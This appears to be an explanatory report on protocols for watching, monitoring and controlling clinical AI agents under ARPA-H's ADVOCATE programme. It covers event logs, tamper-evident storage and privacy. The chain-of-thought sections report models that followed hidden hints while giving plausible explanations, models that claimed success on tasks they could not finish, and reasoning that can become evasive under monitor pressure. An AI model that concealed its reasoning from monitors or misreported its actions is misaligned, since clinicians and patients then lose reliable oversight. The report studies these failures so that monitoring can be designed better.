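# Standard protocols for watching, monitoring and controlling a clinical AI agent in use

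## What a clinical AI agent does, and the call for a common oversight protocol

A clinical AI agent is software that pursues a care task for a patient over several steps and can act along the way, for example by messaging the patient or changing a prescription. It works between clinic visits, often when no clinician is watching. The people responsible for the patient therefore need to be able to see what the agent is doing, judge it, change its behaviour and, if necessary, stop it. Each manufacturer can build its own dashboard and off switch. The alternative is a protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for the messages that two systems exchange and for what each must do on receiving them. A protocol would let one hospital's oversight tools work with agents from many manufacturers.

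ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) makes the most explicit call for such a protocol. ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, is a US government agency that funds outside teams to attempt ambitious health technology. The document, dated 13 January 2026, is an invitation to bid for funding under the ADVOCATE programme. ARPA-H wants an agent that looks after people with heart disease at home, and a supervisory agent, which is separate AI software that watches the clinical agent and can hold, change or stop what it does.

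### From prediction to action

For example, a patient with heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump well enough and fluid builds up in the body, steps on a connected scale at home each morning. Over three days the patient's weight rises by 2 kg, and in heart failure a gain that fast often means retained fluid. A clinical agent picks up the readings and proposes to raise the patient's furosemide from 40 to 80 mg a day and to order a blood test for potassium. Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. It also flushes out potassium, and the agent proposes the test because too little potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

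If the 2 kg is fluid and nobody responds, the patient may end up in hospital short of breath. If it is not fluid, doubling the dose can dehydrate the patient and injure the kidneys. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) quotes Rahul Deo, chief medical officer of the heart care company Atman Health, as saying of heart failure drugs in general that "a single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department".

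Older kinds of software would handle the same readings differently. A prediction tool would turn them into a number, such as the chance of a hospital admission within 30 days, and a clinician would decide what to do. A chatbot would answer only if the patient asked whether 2 kg matters. In both cases, the software does nothing after producing its output. The agent has a standing task, takes in new data without a prompt, picks the next step and has permission to carry it out in other systems.

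The line between agents and chatbots is less firm than this suggests. If a chatbot tells someone to double a dose and they do, it has changed their treatment, and no prescription record will show it. The distinction still matters for oversight, because little remains to interrupt once a chatbot has answered. After an agent acts, an order is still on its way to a pharmacy, a blood test has yet to be read and a follow-up message has yet to be sent, and someone outside the system can step in at each point.

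Under ARPA-H's plan, a clinician would "prescribe" the agent to a patient. The agent would then answer questions, offer possible diagnoses and treatment plans, reschedule appointments and bring in the clinical team when needed. It would also start and change prescriptions on its own for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). The solicitation classes some of this work as "high risk functions that need to be continuously monitored and controlled".

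### The parties around the agent

In the furosemide case, the patient supplies the weights and may or may not take the tablets. The clinician who put the patient on the agent remains the person to call when it reaches its limits. The health system, meaning the hospital or care organisation that deploys the agent, chooses which activities the agent may carry out. The manufacturer is the organisation legally responsible for the agent as a product. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software that manages prescriptions in this way as a medical device.

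The manufacturer of a clinical AI agent usually builds on an AI model supplied by another company. ARPA-H put building a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as those behind commercial chatbots) from scratch outside the scope of ADVOCATE, so its teams will build on existing models. One of these teams is the clinical AI company UpDoc. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as UpDoc's supporters but does not specify their roles. Relying on another company's model complicates oversight, because a supplier that updates its model can change how an agent talks or reasons while the manufacturer's own code stays the same, and the health system may have no contract with that supplier.

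### An agent the FDA has already cleared

UpDoc also makes the clearest existing example of a clinical agent, an insulin product of the same name that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The clearance letter and summary (FDA, 2025) describe software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician uses a web portal to set a plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the blood glucose target and what should happen when glucose runs too low or too high. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or keypad, or through a connected meter. The software then calculates the next dose according to the plan and instructs the patient.

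The software has built-in limits. It may not change a dose by more than 20 per cent in a single adjustment unless the clinician has specified otherwise. It may raise a dose no more than once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It may lower a dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The portal keeps a dated log of instructions, readings, symptoms and changes to the plan, which the clinician can export.

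UpDoc's product is much narrower than the agent ARPA-H wants. Under its approach, a clinician in the furosemide case would have had to write down beforehand that a gain of 2 kg in three days calls for 80 mg. The regulatory route was correspondingly modest. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". The agency found it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator, based on software, cybersecurity and usability tests. UpDoc submitted no clinical testing. The clearance includes a plan for changes that the company may make without a new application, such as adding insulin products or languages. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

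The FDA's documents refer to a "Conversation Service" and do not mention language models, but UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its product was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) takes that narrow scope as a hint of where the FDA is heading with clinical AI generally.

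It is less clear how widely the product is used. The company reported initial deployments at four health systems and named three: Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. But in the same release, a doctor at Allegheny was still "looking forward to introducing" it. So clinical agents have reached health systems, though probably not yet in large numbers.

UpDoc's safeguards are specific to its product. The FDA's documents describe a portal for clinicians and an app for patients, but no channel through which another company's software could monitor the agent's work or withhold a dose. A hospital with one such product can manage with one portal, but one with agents for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease from different manufacturers would have a portal for each, with different logs and different ways of locking the system.

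### The ADVOCATE programme

ADVOCATE has three kinds of team. The first builds the clinical agent. The second builds the supervisory agent, which must work for any disease and with other manufacturers' agents. ARPA-H hopes the FDA will formally qualify this supervisory agent as a tool. The third consists of health systems, which supply patient records and clinicians for development and then run the trials. ARPA-H announced the awards on 9 September 2026, committing up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million programme.

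| Team | Role | Announced approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Clinical agent | Voice-first language model in front of a rule-based clinical decision engine |
| Tempus AI | Clinical agent | Extension of its patient app Olivia, with deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Clinical agent | Language model for conversation; clinician-built rules check each proposed action before it runs |
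| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | An outlier filter, then rule-based screening, then an auditing agent that gives reasons for each claim |
| Duke University | Health system trials | Five health systems and rural sites, using Epic and Oracle record software |
| Kaiser Permanente | Health system trials | 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, using Epic |

The solicitation sets out a 39-month program in two phases, though the award announcement rounds the length up to four years. Phase 1 lasts 24 months and has two halves. In the first, the teams build prototypes, and an independent evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tests them on synthetic patients from month nine. In the second, the teams prepare products for submission to the FDA, and the evaluator compares the clinical agents with cardiologists from month 21, using real people or simulated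 patients. ARPA-H may drop teams after each half.

Phase 2 takes the remaining 15 months. Health systems will randomise patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Kaiser also plans "shadow-mode" deployments, which normally means running software on live data without letting its output affect care. According to Duke's research institute, DCRI, the Duke consortium will evaluate the supervisory agents as well as the clinical ones. Counting from the September awards, these trials would begin around September 2028 and end around December 2029.

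ARPA-H does not want the clinical agent to work alone, since even an agent that meets its targets could make serious errors. The solicitation requires an agent to keep its serious error rate below 3 per cent to pass Phase 1, but the table of targets gives no denominator. If the figure refers to actions, an agent that met the target could still make nearly 30 serious errors in every 1,000 dose changes. At present, clinicians catch such errors by approving each output before it reaches the patient. ARPA-H states that the overarching goal of the supervisory work is to end the need for this approval of every output, because it limits how many patients an agent can serve. The supervisory agent would decide which actions may proceed and which must go to a clinician. The connection between the two agents would therefore be very important, since on many days it would be the only check on a dose change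 before the patient takes the medicine.

### What ARPA-H asks of the protocol

The fullest statement is a paragraph on how the teams building the two kinds of agent should work together. They are to develop a "standardized Remote Monitoring & Control open-source protocol" for secure communication between the clinical and the supervisory agent in under 100 milliseconds. The protocol must let a supervisory agent, including an external one:

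- continuously track and analyse the clinical reasoning in the agent's conversations with patients and in its interpretation of their data;
- exert "direct live control" over care management functions and change their operational settings;
- automatically track clinical outcomes and key operational metrics.

"Open source" here applies to the protocol. ARPA-H strongly prefers that the supervisory agent be open source too, but Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, told Fierce Healthcare for its article *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the agency had not mandated this. He added that the clinical agents would almost certainly be proprietary. Using an open protocol between closed products is workable and common in computing, but outsiders will learn about an agent only what the protocol requires it to report.

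The 100 milliseconds must be a limit on passing messages, because the solicitation allows the supervisory agent up to three seconds to respond in the first year and up to one second in year two. Stanford's auditing stage may well need longer than that. The delay hardly matters for the furosemide order, because tomorrow's tablets can wait a few minutes for a decision. Speed matters more when the agent is on the telephone and the patient hears each piece of advice as the software produces it. ARPA-H does not distinguish between these two situations, and the paragraph does not specify whether the 100 milliseconds covers one direction or the round trip.

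"Clinical reasoning" is the least settled term in the three requirements. In an agent built around a language model, it might mean the text the model generates before answering. Atman's agent makes its clinical decisions outside the language model, in an engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria, and Hodson reports that it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. UpDoc's rules check actions that another component has proposed. A supervisory agent would therefore receive different material from each system as "clinical reasoning", and a common protocol has to either accept all of it or specify which kind it requires.

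Live control extends to prescription changes, nutrition advice and help in finding care, all of which the solicitation elsewhere includes in "care management functions." The paragraph contains no list of commands, message format, rule on who may issue an order or instruction for what the clinical agent should do if the connection drops. ARPA-H also told bidders, in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, to propose their own data models, programming interfaces and tools for coordinating agents.

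ARPA-H does not appear to have published a draft of the protocol. Neither its programme page, *ADVOCATE*, as of 3 December 2026, nor its September announcement contains one. ARPA-H said in the announcement that the teams would develop technical interfaces "throughout the program", so working versions may be circulating among them. In the solicitation, ARPA-H expects first prototypes of both agents after six months, around March 2027, and the agents will need some form of connection soon after that. However, the solicitation sets performance targets for the two agents but none for the protocol, so a team could meet every target with a connection that no one else can use.

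ADVOCATE's make-up adds to that temptation, because three clinical agents and one supervisory agent need only three connections, and engineers could build each by hand. A shared protocol saves work later, as the number of agents grows. Ten clinical agents and four supervisory agents would need up to 40 integrations if each pair had its own, but only 14 if each product implemented the same protocol once. Having a single supervisory team also makes the programme a weak test of the protocol. Only Stanford's software will use the supervisory side, so nobody will find out whether a second supplier could build software from the text that behaves the same way.

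### Visibility, monitoring and control

ARPA-H wants the protocol to provide "remote visibility, monitoring, and control" but doesn't define these terms. They are easy to confuse, and a manufacturer can offer one without the other two. Visibility is outside access to a record of what the agent received, what it did and what it was running on, such as its model version. Monitoring is judging that record against a standard of safety or quality, either while the agent is working or afterward. Control is using an outside command to change what the running agent does or is allowed to do.

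Suppose the agent in the furosemide case sends the hospital a complete log, with the patient's weights, the records it looked up, the proposed 80 mg dose and the software version. The log is stored, and nobody opens it until the patient's family complains. The hospital has visibility throughout, but no person or program checks the dose before the order reaches the pharmacy, and the hospital has no command to hold the order.

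An AI agent can be monitored without anyone outside seeing the record. A manufacturer might build a checker into its product that scores every dose change against a set of rules but releases only a monthly error rate. The checker may have scored the step from 40 to 80 mg correctly, but the hospital cannot examine that case or see which rules were applied. Even a supervisory agent with full access to the record may lack control. If it can only raise alerts, the order will go through even if the agent rates it unsafe within a second.

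Control also works without watching or monitoring. Suppose the hospital has sent the agent a setting that forbids any furosemide order above 40 mg a day without a clinician's signature. The setting still stops the order for 80 mg, even if the hospital receives no log and nobody is assessing the agent's decisions. But the patient still carries the extra 2 kg, and the clinician who eventually finds the unsigned order has no record to help them judge whether the agent was right.

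## Visibility: the data a running agent would have to report

Visibility requires a clinical agent's record to leave the product as events happen, in a form that an outsider can read without the manufacturer's help. Manufacturers already keep logs, but a log alone doesn't meet this requirement. The one in UpDoc's portal suits a clinician who wants to review one patient's week. It is little help to a supervisory agent that has to assess a dose change within a second or so, because somebody has to export it first and the file uses the manufacturer's own field names.

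The purpose of the record differs too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates ordinary logging from evidence, which has to be structured and complete enough for an auditor or investigator to reconstruct a decision later. The paper is about business software in general, but a hospital investigating a patient's collapse needs the same kind of evidence.

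Visibility also differs from interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Measurements inside the model showed that it had partly used something closer to a lookup table of approximate sums. A record taken from outside would contain the question, the answer and the model's account of its method, but no trace of the lookup. Hospitals could seldom make such measurements, because suppliers of closed models do not give customers access to the internals.

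### The contents of the event stream

An event stream is a time-ordered series of machine-readable messages in which an agent reports its activity. ARPA-H leaves open which fields the messages should contain. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is more specific. It proposes recording the user's identity, fingerprints of the input data, software and rule versions, outputs, triggered safety rules, clinicians' actions, times and outcomes. The design uses osteoporosis as its worked example and assumes that a clinician confirms high-risk decisions. An agent that talks to patients and changes doses itself would have to report more.

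| Part of the stream | What the agent reports | A failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | The agent, model, rules and settings in use | A supplier's update changes the advice overnight |
| Context and sources | Records and readings consulted, with units and dates | A dose rests on an old result or on another patient's |
| Messages | Everything the patient and the agent wrote or said | The agent overlooks a symptom, or gives advice that never becomes an order |
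| Tool calls | Each request to another system, with its arguments and result | The agent chooses the right dose and sends the wrong one |
| Actions | What the agent proposed, what took effect and which proposal led to it | An order goes through that nobody allowed |
| Reasoning and uncertainty | The stated grounds for a decision and the stated confidence | A decision rests on a false premise |
| Permissions and mode | What the agent was allowed to do at that moment | The agent acts on a permission that the hospital has withdrawn |
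| Faults and delays | Timeouts, retries and lost connections | Staff mistake a broken connection for a quiet day |
| Outcomes | Later test results, admissions and deaths | A decision that looked reasonable harms the patient |

Existing formats, such as FHIR for health data and OpenTelemetry for software activity, could carry many of these fields. Several of the fields are harder to fill in than they look in the table.

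A version number has to cover more than the language model. Xu, Bao and colleagues propose issuing a new version whenever the model, the prompt, the knowledge base or the rules change, since any of these can alter the advice. Identity records also have to cover more than the last program to act. A clinician may authorise an agent that hands part of the job to a second program, which then calls the prescribing system. Tallam notes that existing access systems typically keep only the last caller. An investigator would then see which program placed the order, but could not trace whose authority it used.

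The agent should report the units of every measurement. A creatinine level (a blood test of kidney function) of 1.2 in an American record is the same result as 106 in a European one, and a program that confuses the two scales will badly misjudge how well the kidneys work. If the agent works by telephone, the stream should also include a link to the recording, because speech recognition software can make mistakes in the transcript. If it drops the "not" from "I'm not breathless", the transcript will seem to support a higher dose, and only the audio would reveal the error.

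Outcomes are the data the agent is least able to report. A patient may be admitted to a hospital that isn't connected to the agent, and the agent's data will omit that admission unless the health system obtains the record from an insurer or a regional health information exchange. An outcome event should list the systems searched, so that readers don't take "no admission found" to mean that the patient was never admitted.

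### One dose change as an event record

The table below shows the furosemide case as an event record, with invented values. Every event would also include the patient's code, the agent's version (3.2, with a language model dated 14 May and rule set 41) and its current permission, which is to change diuretic doses by itself, up to 80 mg a day.

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 07:02:10 | Data received | Weight 84.0 kg from the home scale; 82.0 kg three days earlier |
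| 1841 | 07:02:12 | Records read | Furosemide 40 mg once a day; potassium 4.1 mmol/L and normal creatinine, both from a sample 19 days old |
| 1842 | 07:03:05 | Message sent | Questions about breathlessness, swelling, dizziness and missed tablets |
| 1843 | 07:09:31 | Message received | Ankles swollen; no dizziness; no missed tablets |
| 1844 | 07:09:38 | Proposal P1 | Furosemide 80 mg once a day; potassium test within seven days. Reasoning: rapid gain with swelling suggests retained fluid. Confidence: high |
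| 1845 | 07:09:39 | Decision on P1 | Supervisory agent allows both actions |
| 1846 | 07:09:40 | Tool call for P1 | Furosemide order sent; record system accepts it as order 5521 |
| 1847 | 07:09:41 | Tool call for P1 | Potassium test requested; no reply within 10 seconds |
| 1848 | 07:09:52 | Retry for P1 | Same request sent again; record system accepts it as order 5522 |
| 1849 | 07:10:02 | Message sent | New dose, date of the blood test, symptoms that should prompt a call |
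| 1902 | Day 6 | Outcome | Potassium 3.6 mmol/L; weight 82.4 kg |
| 2310 | Day 30 | Outcome | No admission found in the health system's own records |

Recording the model version in each event helps staff trace the effects of an update. Suppose the supplier updated the language model overnight, and by noon the agent had doubled the diuretic dose for three other patients who had gained less than 1 kg. With the version recorded, staff can list every patient the new model has handled and compare its decisions with last week's. Without it, they know of four doses to check but have no quick way to find any others.

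If event 1841 left out the age of the potassium sample, a reviewer could not tell whether it was reasonable to start the higher dose before the new blood test. The value of 4.1 is normal, but the sample could be months old. The agent would also have to report the date the laboratory took the sample, because the result can enter the record much later.

The label P1 links the proposal, the decision and the orders. Without it, if the record system held an order for 80 mg twice a day, nobody could establish that this was the order the supervisory agent allowed at 07:09:39. A record system that receives the label with each request can also recognise a repeat and ignore it. The first request for the blood test may have arrived even though the reply was lost, in which case the retry would otherwise create a second test. A second blood test is a nuisance, but a repeated furosemide order could lead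 to the patient taking 160 mg.

### The case for streaming the agent's reasoning

The stated reasoning in event 1844 is the most disputed field. The argument for sending it has five premises:

1. A record of actions alone leaves some errors undetected.
2. The agent produces a text in which it works through the case before acting.
3. That text reflects what produced the action.
4. A supervisor can read it well enough to find the errors.
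5. Watching the text does not make it less informative.

There is fairly good evidence that monitoring an agent's actions alone is not enough. An order for 80 mg looks the same whether the agent noticed the swollen ankles or mixed up two patients' weights. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave AI monitors different parts of a model's output and asked them to detect particular behaviours, such as cheating on a coding task. They multiplied the share of cases with the behaviour that each monitor flagged by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did clearly worse than those that saw only the reasoning, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Some tests used diagnostic questions, but most came from coding, mathematics and science.

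Whether a suitable text exists depends on how the manufacturer built the agent. Atman's decision engine can report which of its rules applied, and that report is faithful because those rules selected the dose. This guarantee does not extend to the language model's reading of what the patient said. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Any language model will also write an explanation on request. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats prompted explanations from ordinary models as less trustworthy, because they come under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. A protocol should therefore require the text to be labelled as a rule trace, a chain of thought or a requested explanation. Some suppliers withhold the chain of thought, so the manufacturer cannot stream it.

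### How far stated reasoning reflects the decision

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result. For the furosemide explanation to be faithful, the dose would have to depend on the weight gain and the swelling, and the explanation could not omit any other important influence. They estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers rely on chains of thought as if they met this standard. The assumption appears to be common, though the sample is small and a language model classified the papers.

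Tests on medical questions give good reason to doubt that a model's explanation shows what drove its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 medical licensing questions to GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases and usually followed it anyway. In practice, the hint might be a patient's remark that a neighbour with the same condition takes 80 mg. If the remark changed the decision but the explanation cited only the patient's weight and swelling, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

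The same team asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues read this as likely evidence that the steps were justifications after the fact. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a cardiologist who sees rapid weight gain, swollen ankles and breathlessness would also reach the same conclusion with any one of them missing. The team also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. However, the models had initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, and average accuracy fell slightly after the deletions.

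In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in the questions they gave to AI models. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9 per cent of such edits were not reflected in the reasoning and did not change the answer. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of a sample of edited questions, so the unchanged answers are less worrying than the failure to register the edits in the reasoning. A supervisor would read the reasoning to find out what the agent had noticed. The models were small and well behind what a manufacturer could buy in late 2026, so the rate may be lower in a current product.

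How informative a model's stated reasoning is seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A plausible reason is that a model that can answer at once gains nothing from writing out steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics, where responses to harder problem sets more often contained a step that substantially changed the likely answer. If the same holds in medicine, stated reasoning will be least informative for routine dose changes, which are most of what a clinical agent does.

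It also matters which text the supervisor receives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed a misleading hint on general knowledge and science questions. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the chain of thought and the answer shown to the user in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords, some as ordinary as "source" and "pattern". The difference between the chain of thought and the answer is still large enough to conclude that a stream carrying only the final explanation would leave out much of what a supervisor needs.

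### What a supervisor can still learn

Researchers disagree about how much unfaithfulness matters. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) holds that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues argue, in effect, that a monitor only has to predict some property of the agent's behaviour, and that an incomplete chain of thought can be enough for that.

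For a dose change, Guan and colleagues seem right about finding errors but less so about ruling them out. Suppose the reasoning in event 1844 had included the claim that potassium was normal last week. The supervisory agent could check this against event 1841, see that the sample was 19 days old and hold the order. It would not need to know whether the claim had affected the dose. But reasoning with no visible flaw is a poor reason to let an order through, because the clinical agent may have left out what influenced its decision. A supervisor should check the dose and the data separately, and treat the reasoning as one more place to look for errors. Barez and colleagues take a similar position. They would keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but require separate verification before anyone treats them as explanations.

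Such text can help human readers. In an experiment with written radiology cases, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step explanations helped physicians more than lists of possible diagnoses did, apparently because the physicians could better judge whether the model was right. It is harder to identify which sentence determined the model's answer. Du and colleagues restarted small models from each step of their reasoning, 50 times per step, to see how the likely answer changed. Of two nearly identical remarks about rechecking for an error, one changed nothing, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the text could only partly identify the important steps.

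A supervisory agent could also ask the clinical agent follow-up questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that such questions made models easier to monitor, and that the reasoning a model wrote while answering them revealed more than the answers did. A protocol could have the supervisory agent ask, for example, whether the patient's own opinion influenced the dose. This would be useful because monitoring did very poorly on OpenAI's test of whether a model sides with the user in a personal dispute. Asking takes time, though, so it would suit a prescription better than a live telephone call.

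The remaining premise, that watching does no damage, depends on how the agent is trained. If a manufacturer trains an agent to avoid alarming its monitor, the agent may learn to produce reasoning that raises no alarm while its behaviour stays the same. Guan and colleagues put simple versions of this pressure on models, and their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can restore much of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* is also somewhat reassuring, since a model that cannot easily control its reasoning is less able to hide things there. That degree of control could change from one model to the next, so manufacturers would have to repeat these tests after each update. They would also have to disclose whether they train on the reasoning they stream.

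### Completeness and integrity

The numbers in the first column of the event record let a receiver detect gaps. If event 1848 arrives straight after 1846, the supervisory agent can request 1847 again. Numbering doesn't reveal a broken connection if no later events arrive, because a disconnected agent then looks like an idle one. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message sent every few seconds that confirms the agent is running and gives its latest event number.

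Timestamps from two systems can be misleading if their clocks disagree. Suppose the supervisory agent had sent a command to hold the order at 07:09:42. The clinical agent's log puts the order at 07:09:40, apparently too early for the command to have stopped it. But if the clinical agent's clock was three seconds slow, the order went out at 07:09:43, and the agent may have ignored the hold. Both systems should therefore set their clocks against a common reference and report how far off they might be. The clinical agent should also record when each command arrived, because it could not have obeyed a hold it had not yet received.

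Events should go into append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions, so a correction becomes a new entry and the mistake stays on record. Engineers can make tampering detectable by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone later alters event 1844, its hash no longer matches the one stored in event 1845. Tallam built the core of such a system and found that its tamper detection worked as designed, though not yet in a full deployment. A manufacturer that controls the whole store could still recompute every hash after altering an entry, so the health system should keep its own copy of the store, or at least of the latest hash.

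Xu, Bao and colleagues also hash the input data, so an auditor can check that a record still matches what the agent read without storing a second copy. Hashing alone does not hide short values well. Potassium between 2.0 and 7.0, to one decimal place, has only 51 possible values, so anyone could compute all 51 hashes and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this.

None of these measures helps if the original entry is false. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks they could not complete, for example because every tool call failed, and checked whether the models admitted it. Some claimed success, and in some of those cases the reasoning contained no sign of the problem. With the potassium request in event 1847, the agent could likewise tell the patient that a test is booked when the laboratory has no request.

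The system that carries out an action should therefore report it too. The hospital's record system would report order 5521 with its dose and time, and the pharmacy would report what it dispensed. If an order appears only in the agent's record, the patient may have been told to take tablets that the pharmacy was never asked to supply. An order that carries the agent's credentials but appears only in the hospital's record is more serious, because the agent, or someone using its credentials, has acted outside the stream. Even matching records don't show that the patient took the tablets.

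### Privacy and three views of one stream

A stream this detailed also records someone's illness and daily life. ARPA-H requires role-based access controls, audit logs, and de-identified, aggregated data for regulators. Under the minimum necessary principle in US health privacy law, an organisation should limit most uses and disclosures of health information to what the purpose requires, but disclosures to a clinician for treatment are exempt. One stream can serve people with different purposes if each has a separate view of it.

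The clinician needs an identified record of their own patients, mostly in summary. In the furosemide case, the summary would include the new dose, the reason for it, the date of the blood test and anything unresolved, with the full conversation also available. A health system's safety team needs to know things such as how often version 3.2 raises diuretics and how many blood test requests fail. The team can use records with codes in place of names for this, and open an identified record when it investigates a particular event. A regulator mainly needs totals across health systems, by version, including the number of patients treated, since nine admissions among 100 patients is a much higher rate than nine among 10,000. The regulator can't tell from totals why admissions rose, so it also needs a way to request individual cases from the health system that holds the key to the codes.

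The supervisory agent fits none of these views well. It needs nearly everything to judge a dose before the order goes out: the conversation, the results, the medication list and the reasoning. ARPA-H wants external supervisory agents to be able to connect, which could give another company all of this data. That company doesn't need names or addresses, and it could delete the conversation after a fixed period while the health system keeps the full record. A protocol that let the health system choose which fields to send would expose less data, but the supervisory agent would be able to detect less.

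De-identification works best on structured data. One standard American method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, voice prints and all dates more specific than a year. Without dates, a regulator can't tell whether the potassium test came before or after the dose change, so the regulator's view should give intervals, such as "day 6". Audio can't be sent because it contains the patient's voice print. Free text is harder to de-identify. A patient may mention a daughter who teaches at the only school in the village, and the agent's reasoning may repeat this detail, which software that searches for names and addresses can miss. For most purposes, the regulator's view should therefore leave out conversations and reasoning.

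Even a table of numbers can identify patients with rare conditions. A county may have only one woman in her thirties who developed heart failure after giving birth, and her neighbours would recognise her from her age, diagnosis and month of admission. Health systems can merge small groups or withhold counts below a threshold, but an agent's unusual failures are likely to occur in unusual patients, whose data these measures hide first. A regulator looking for such failures would have to examine individual records under restricted access. The system should log the name and reason of the person opening a record each time.

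## Monitoring: how a supervisor judges what the agent does

A supervisor, human or software, can monitor an agent by checking a single action before it takes effect, reviewing a sample of finished cases, or watching aggregate figures for drift (a gradual change in performance). These three jobs need different data and run at different speeds.

In the furosemide case, a check could hold the 80 mg order because the potassium result is 19 days old. A month later, a pharmacist reviewing 50 dose changes might notice that the agent seldom asks about missed tablets. Both could miss that the agent raised diuretic doses for 12 per cent of its patients in March and 19 per cent in June, because each increase can look reasonable by itself.

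| Task | Data it needs | Time available | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one action | The proposal, the conversation, current results and medicines, the hospital's rules | A second on the telephone; hours for some orders | Small errors repeated across many patients |
| Reviewing samples | Complete records of finished cases, with later outcomes | Days to weeks | Rare errors |
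| Watching for drift | Counts of actions, errors and outcomes, by software version and patient group | Hours to months, depending on volume | Errors in single patients, and the cause of a change |

Checking proposals also can't catch a failure to act, because an agent that ignores the 2 kg gain proposes nothing to check. ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to assess risk "from action or inaction" and to evaluate what the patient reports as well as what the agent produces. The supervisor would therefore need its own triggers for a check, such as a gain of 2 kg in three days with no proposal within an hour.

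### Checking an action before it takes effect

The simplest checker is a list of rules. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a separate software layer that compares each proposed action with the institution's current policies before the action runs. The layer records why it approved or blocked the action, and it can reduce what the agent may do on its own. Fixed rules behave the same way at every site, which makes them easy to test, but they do not attempt clinical judgement. The layer could confirm that the hospital allows 80 mg without a signature, but it could not determine whether the patient's ankles are swollen from heart failure or a new blood pressure tablet. The paper does not claim that the layer improves safety or reduces workload in practice.

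A language model can compare meanings, which fixed rules do badly. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested both kinds of check on AI agents that handle radiology documents. In one scenario, an agent tried to record the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as completed, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. A rule and a language model both blocked the first attempt, in which the agent had cited an examination for the wrong statement and quoted a passage that was not in the source. Only the language model flagged the second attempt, because "completed" contradicted the biopsy recommendation.

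The checks in that study did prevent harm. In another scenario, a rule blocked an agent because the agent's source belonged to a different examination. When the same agent ran with access permissions as its only safeguard, it skipped a required request for clarification, a high-severity error by the study's criteria. However, two of every three blocks across the study were unnecessary.

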